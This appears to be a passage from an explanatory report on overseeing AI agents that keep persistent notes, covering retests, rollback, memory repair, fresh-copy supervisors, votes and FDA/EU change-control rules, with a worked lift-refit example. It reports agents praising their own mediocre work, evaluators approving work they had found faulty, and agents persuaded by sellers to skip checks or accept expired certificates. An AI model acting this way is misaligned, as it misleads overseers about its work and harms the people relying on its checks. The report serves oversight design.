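| 200 orders, roll back at 6 failures | 1.6% | 94% |

With the strict 50-order test, the company would discard a healthy agent's notes in about two months out of five. With the lenient one, it would take a little over two tests on average to catch a drifted agent. Running 200 orders solves both problems but requires four times as much testing. Even then, the test catches only drift that affects the agent's handling of the test orders. If the agent has become too lenient with a seller it first dealt with in May, test orders written in January won't reveal it.

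Returning to an old version also discards good notes, and it may not repair the damage. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, studied 150 failed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. In each, a planted, outdated, misattributed or badly summarised memory had led an agent running on GPT-4o to a wrong answer. Clearing the whole memory and answering again gave the right answer in only 41% of cases, because the agent had also lost information it needed. Their method uses records of which memories fed into which claims, actions and later notes. It deletes the faulty memory, keeps whatever has independent support and redoes only the steps that affect the answer. This gave the right answer in 85% of cases, compared with 77% when a language model judged for itself which steps to redo.

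Some repaired agents made the same mistake when they received the request again. The proportion of all cases that stayed fixed is the recovery rate multiplied by the share of repairs that lasted.

| Method | Right answer after repair | Of those, failed again | Stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all memory | 41% | 20% | 33% |
| Trace the fault and redo affected steps | 85% | 27% | 63% |
| Language model judges what to redo | 77% | 12% | 68% |
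| Delete the fault and redo nearly every step | 84% | 7% | 78% |

On this measure, the tracing method did slightly worse than the language-model judge. Redoing nearly everything worked best but took 24 model calls per case, compared with about six for tracing. The tracing method was weakest on outdated facts, where 78% of its repairs failed again. Every method was also told in advance which memories were faulty, which a company that has only seen its agent fail a retest wouldn't know.

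*AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint but keeps a memory of the failed attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) uses a similar scheme, in which a reviewer chooses the checkpoint and sees how often the agent has already returned to it without success. Restoring a checkpoint helps when an earlier action has blocked progress, but not when the agent's only problem is a false belief that the evidence in its memory already contradicts. The note the agent keeps can also be too broad, such as "avoid northern sellers" after a single late delivery.

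None of these methods can unsend an email or cancel a signed contract. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the research they surveyed and also treat it as a new opening for attackers. For example, a dishonest seller would benefit if the company restored a version of the agent from before it learned to refuse that seller.

### Fresh copies as supervisors

Finnveden and colleagues propose that fresher copies of an experienced agent retest it often and supervise it on long jobs. A fresher copy can't always tell whether an action was the best one, but it can stop a catastrophic one. For example, a fresh copy of the purchasing agent wouldn't know why the experienced agent pays one seller 5% more, but it would notice a missing certificate.

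Another proposed design takes a majority vote among many agents with slightly different pasts. This cancels out random drift but fails when something pushes all the agents the same way. If a persuasive seller has emailed all five agents in a vote, and each independently has a 60% chance of being persuaded, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Adding a fresh copy that has never read those emails would help more here than adding another agent that has.

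Commercial products already use a simple form of this design. In Anthropic's hosted service, a grader with its own context window checks an agent's output against a written standard, so the agent's reasoning doesn't influence the grader. Anthropic reports that this raised task success by up to ten percentage points.

A supervisor that starts fresh isn't necessarily strict. Anthropic's post on harness design reports that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that a separate evaluator was much easier to make sceptical. But the first versions of the evaluator found real faults and then reasoned their way to approving the work anyway. Its judgments seemed reasonable only after several rounds of reading its logs and rewriting its instructions. In one comparison, using a planner, a builder and an evaluator cost more than 20 times as much as using a single agent, but only the three-agent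 version produced a game that responded to the player's input.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators of medical devices faced a similar choice before language-model agents existed. In an April 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, from adaptive ones, which change as they learn in use. Nearly all the software it had cleared until then was locked. If makers had to apply again for every significant change, they would have little reason to let a device improve.

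The FDA's answer was the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In the plan, which is part of the application, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and their expected benefits and risks, including their combined effect. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

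The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has a comparable rule for the systems it classes as high-risk, which need a new compliance assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs for its later operation. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

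An agent that orders brake pads almost certainly falls outside both sets of rules, though the company could adopt the method. Its plan might let the agent's developers add sellers and update reference prices each month after a set test, but require the director's approval for any change to what counts as certified. The company should compare each version with the original as well as the previous one. If each update is allowed to lower the share of properly checked orders by 2%, ten updates can take it from 100% to about 82%.

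Notes files don't fit neatly into these categories. An agent with frozen weights and a growing notes file looks locked to anyone who inspects only the model, but its behaviour is adaptive. Under a plan that covers only new releases of the model, the notes would change every day without anyone's approval.

### A lift refit under two designs

Suppose the company refits a lift over three weeks, with 30 linked orders. In the fresh-context design, the agent starts each order with an empty context, then reads its instructions and an order list in which it may change only the status of each item. In the retest design, the agent keeps free-form notes. Every Friday, the company runs a copy of the agent on the 200 test orders and restores the previous week's notes if the copy fails six or more.

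On the first Tuesday, the agent skips the price comparison because a motor is urgent. Under the fresh-context design, the next copy never sees this example, so the shortcut doesn't carry over. The agent with notes may write "no need to compare prices when urgent" and follow that rule until Friday. If Friday's test includes enough urgent orders, the company catches the note, but it has already paid for that week's orders.

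Later that week, a seller explains that the renewal of an expired certificate is only waiting on the lab. The fresh-context agent has nowhere to record this and will reject the next expired certificate. The agent that keeps notes may start accepting expired certificates. The Friday test will catch this if it includes expired certificates, but the rollback will also delete the note that the northern warehouse has changed its closing time.

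The fresh-context design does worse when a task depends on earlier events. If a seller agrees by email to take back unused cable, the persistent agent writes that down, but a list with only a status field has no place for it, so the company pays for cable it could have returned. The developers could add a field for agreed terms, but a dishonest seller could then get a false term recorded, such as "no certificate needed for this batch". The retest would probably miss that entry too, because none of its orders involve this seller.

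Neither design catches an ordinary clerical error. If the agent reads that the motor has left the factory and marks it as delivered, each fresh copy relies on that list, and one of them books the fitters for Wednesday. The persistent agent makes the same booking from its notes, and January's test orders don't reveal the mistake because they don't include this motor. Neither design corrects the agent's belief that a fair price is the lowest one, since every fresh copy starts with that belief and the test orders were graded by the same standard.

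The company could catch the delivery error under either design if the ordering software accepted "delivered" only when the warehouse had scanned the part. The software could also check each certificate number with the laboratory that issued it, so the seller's excuse would do no harm.
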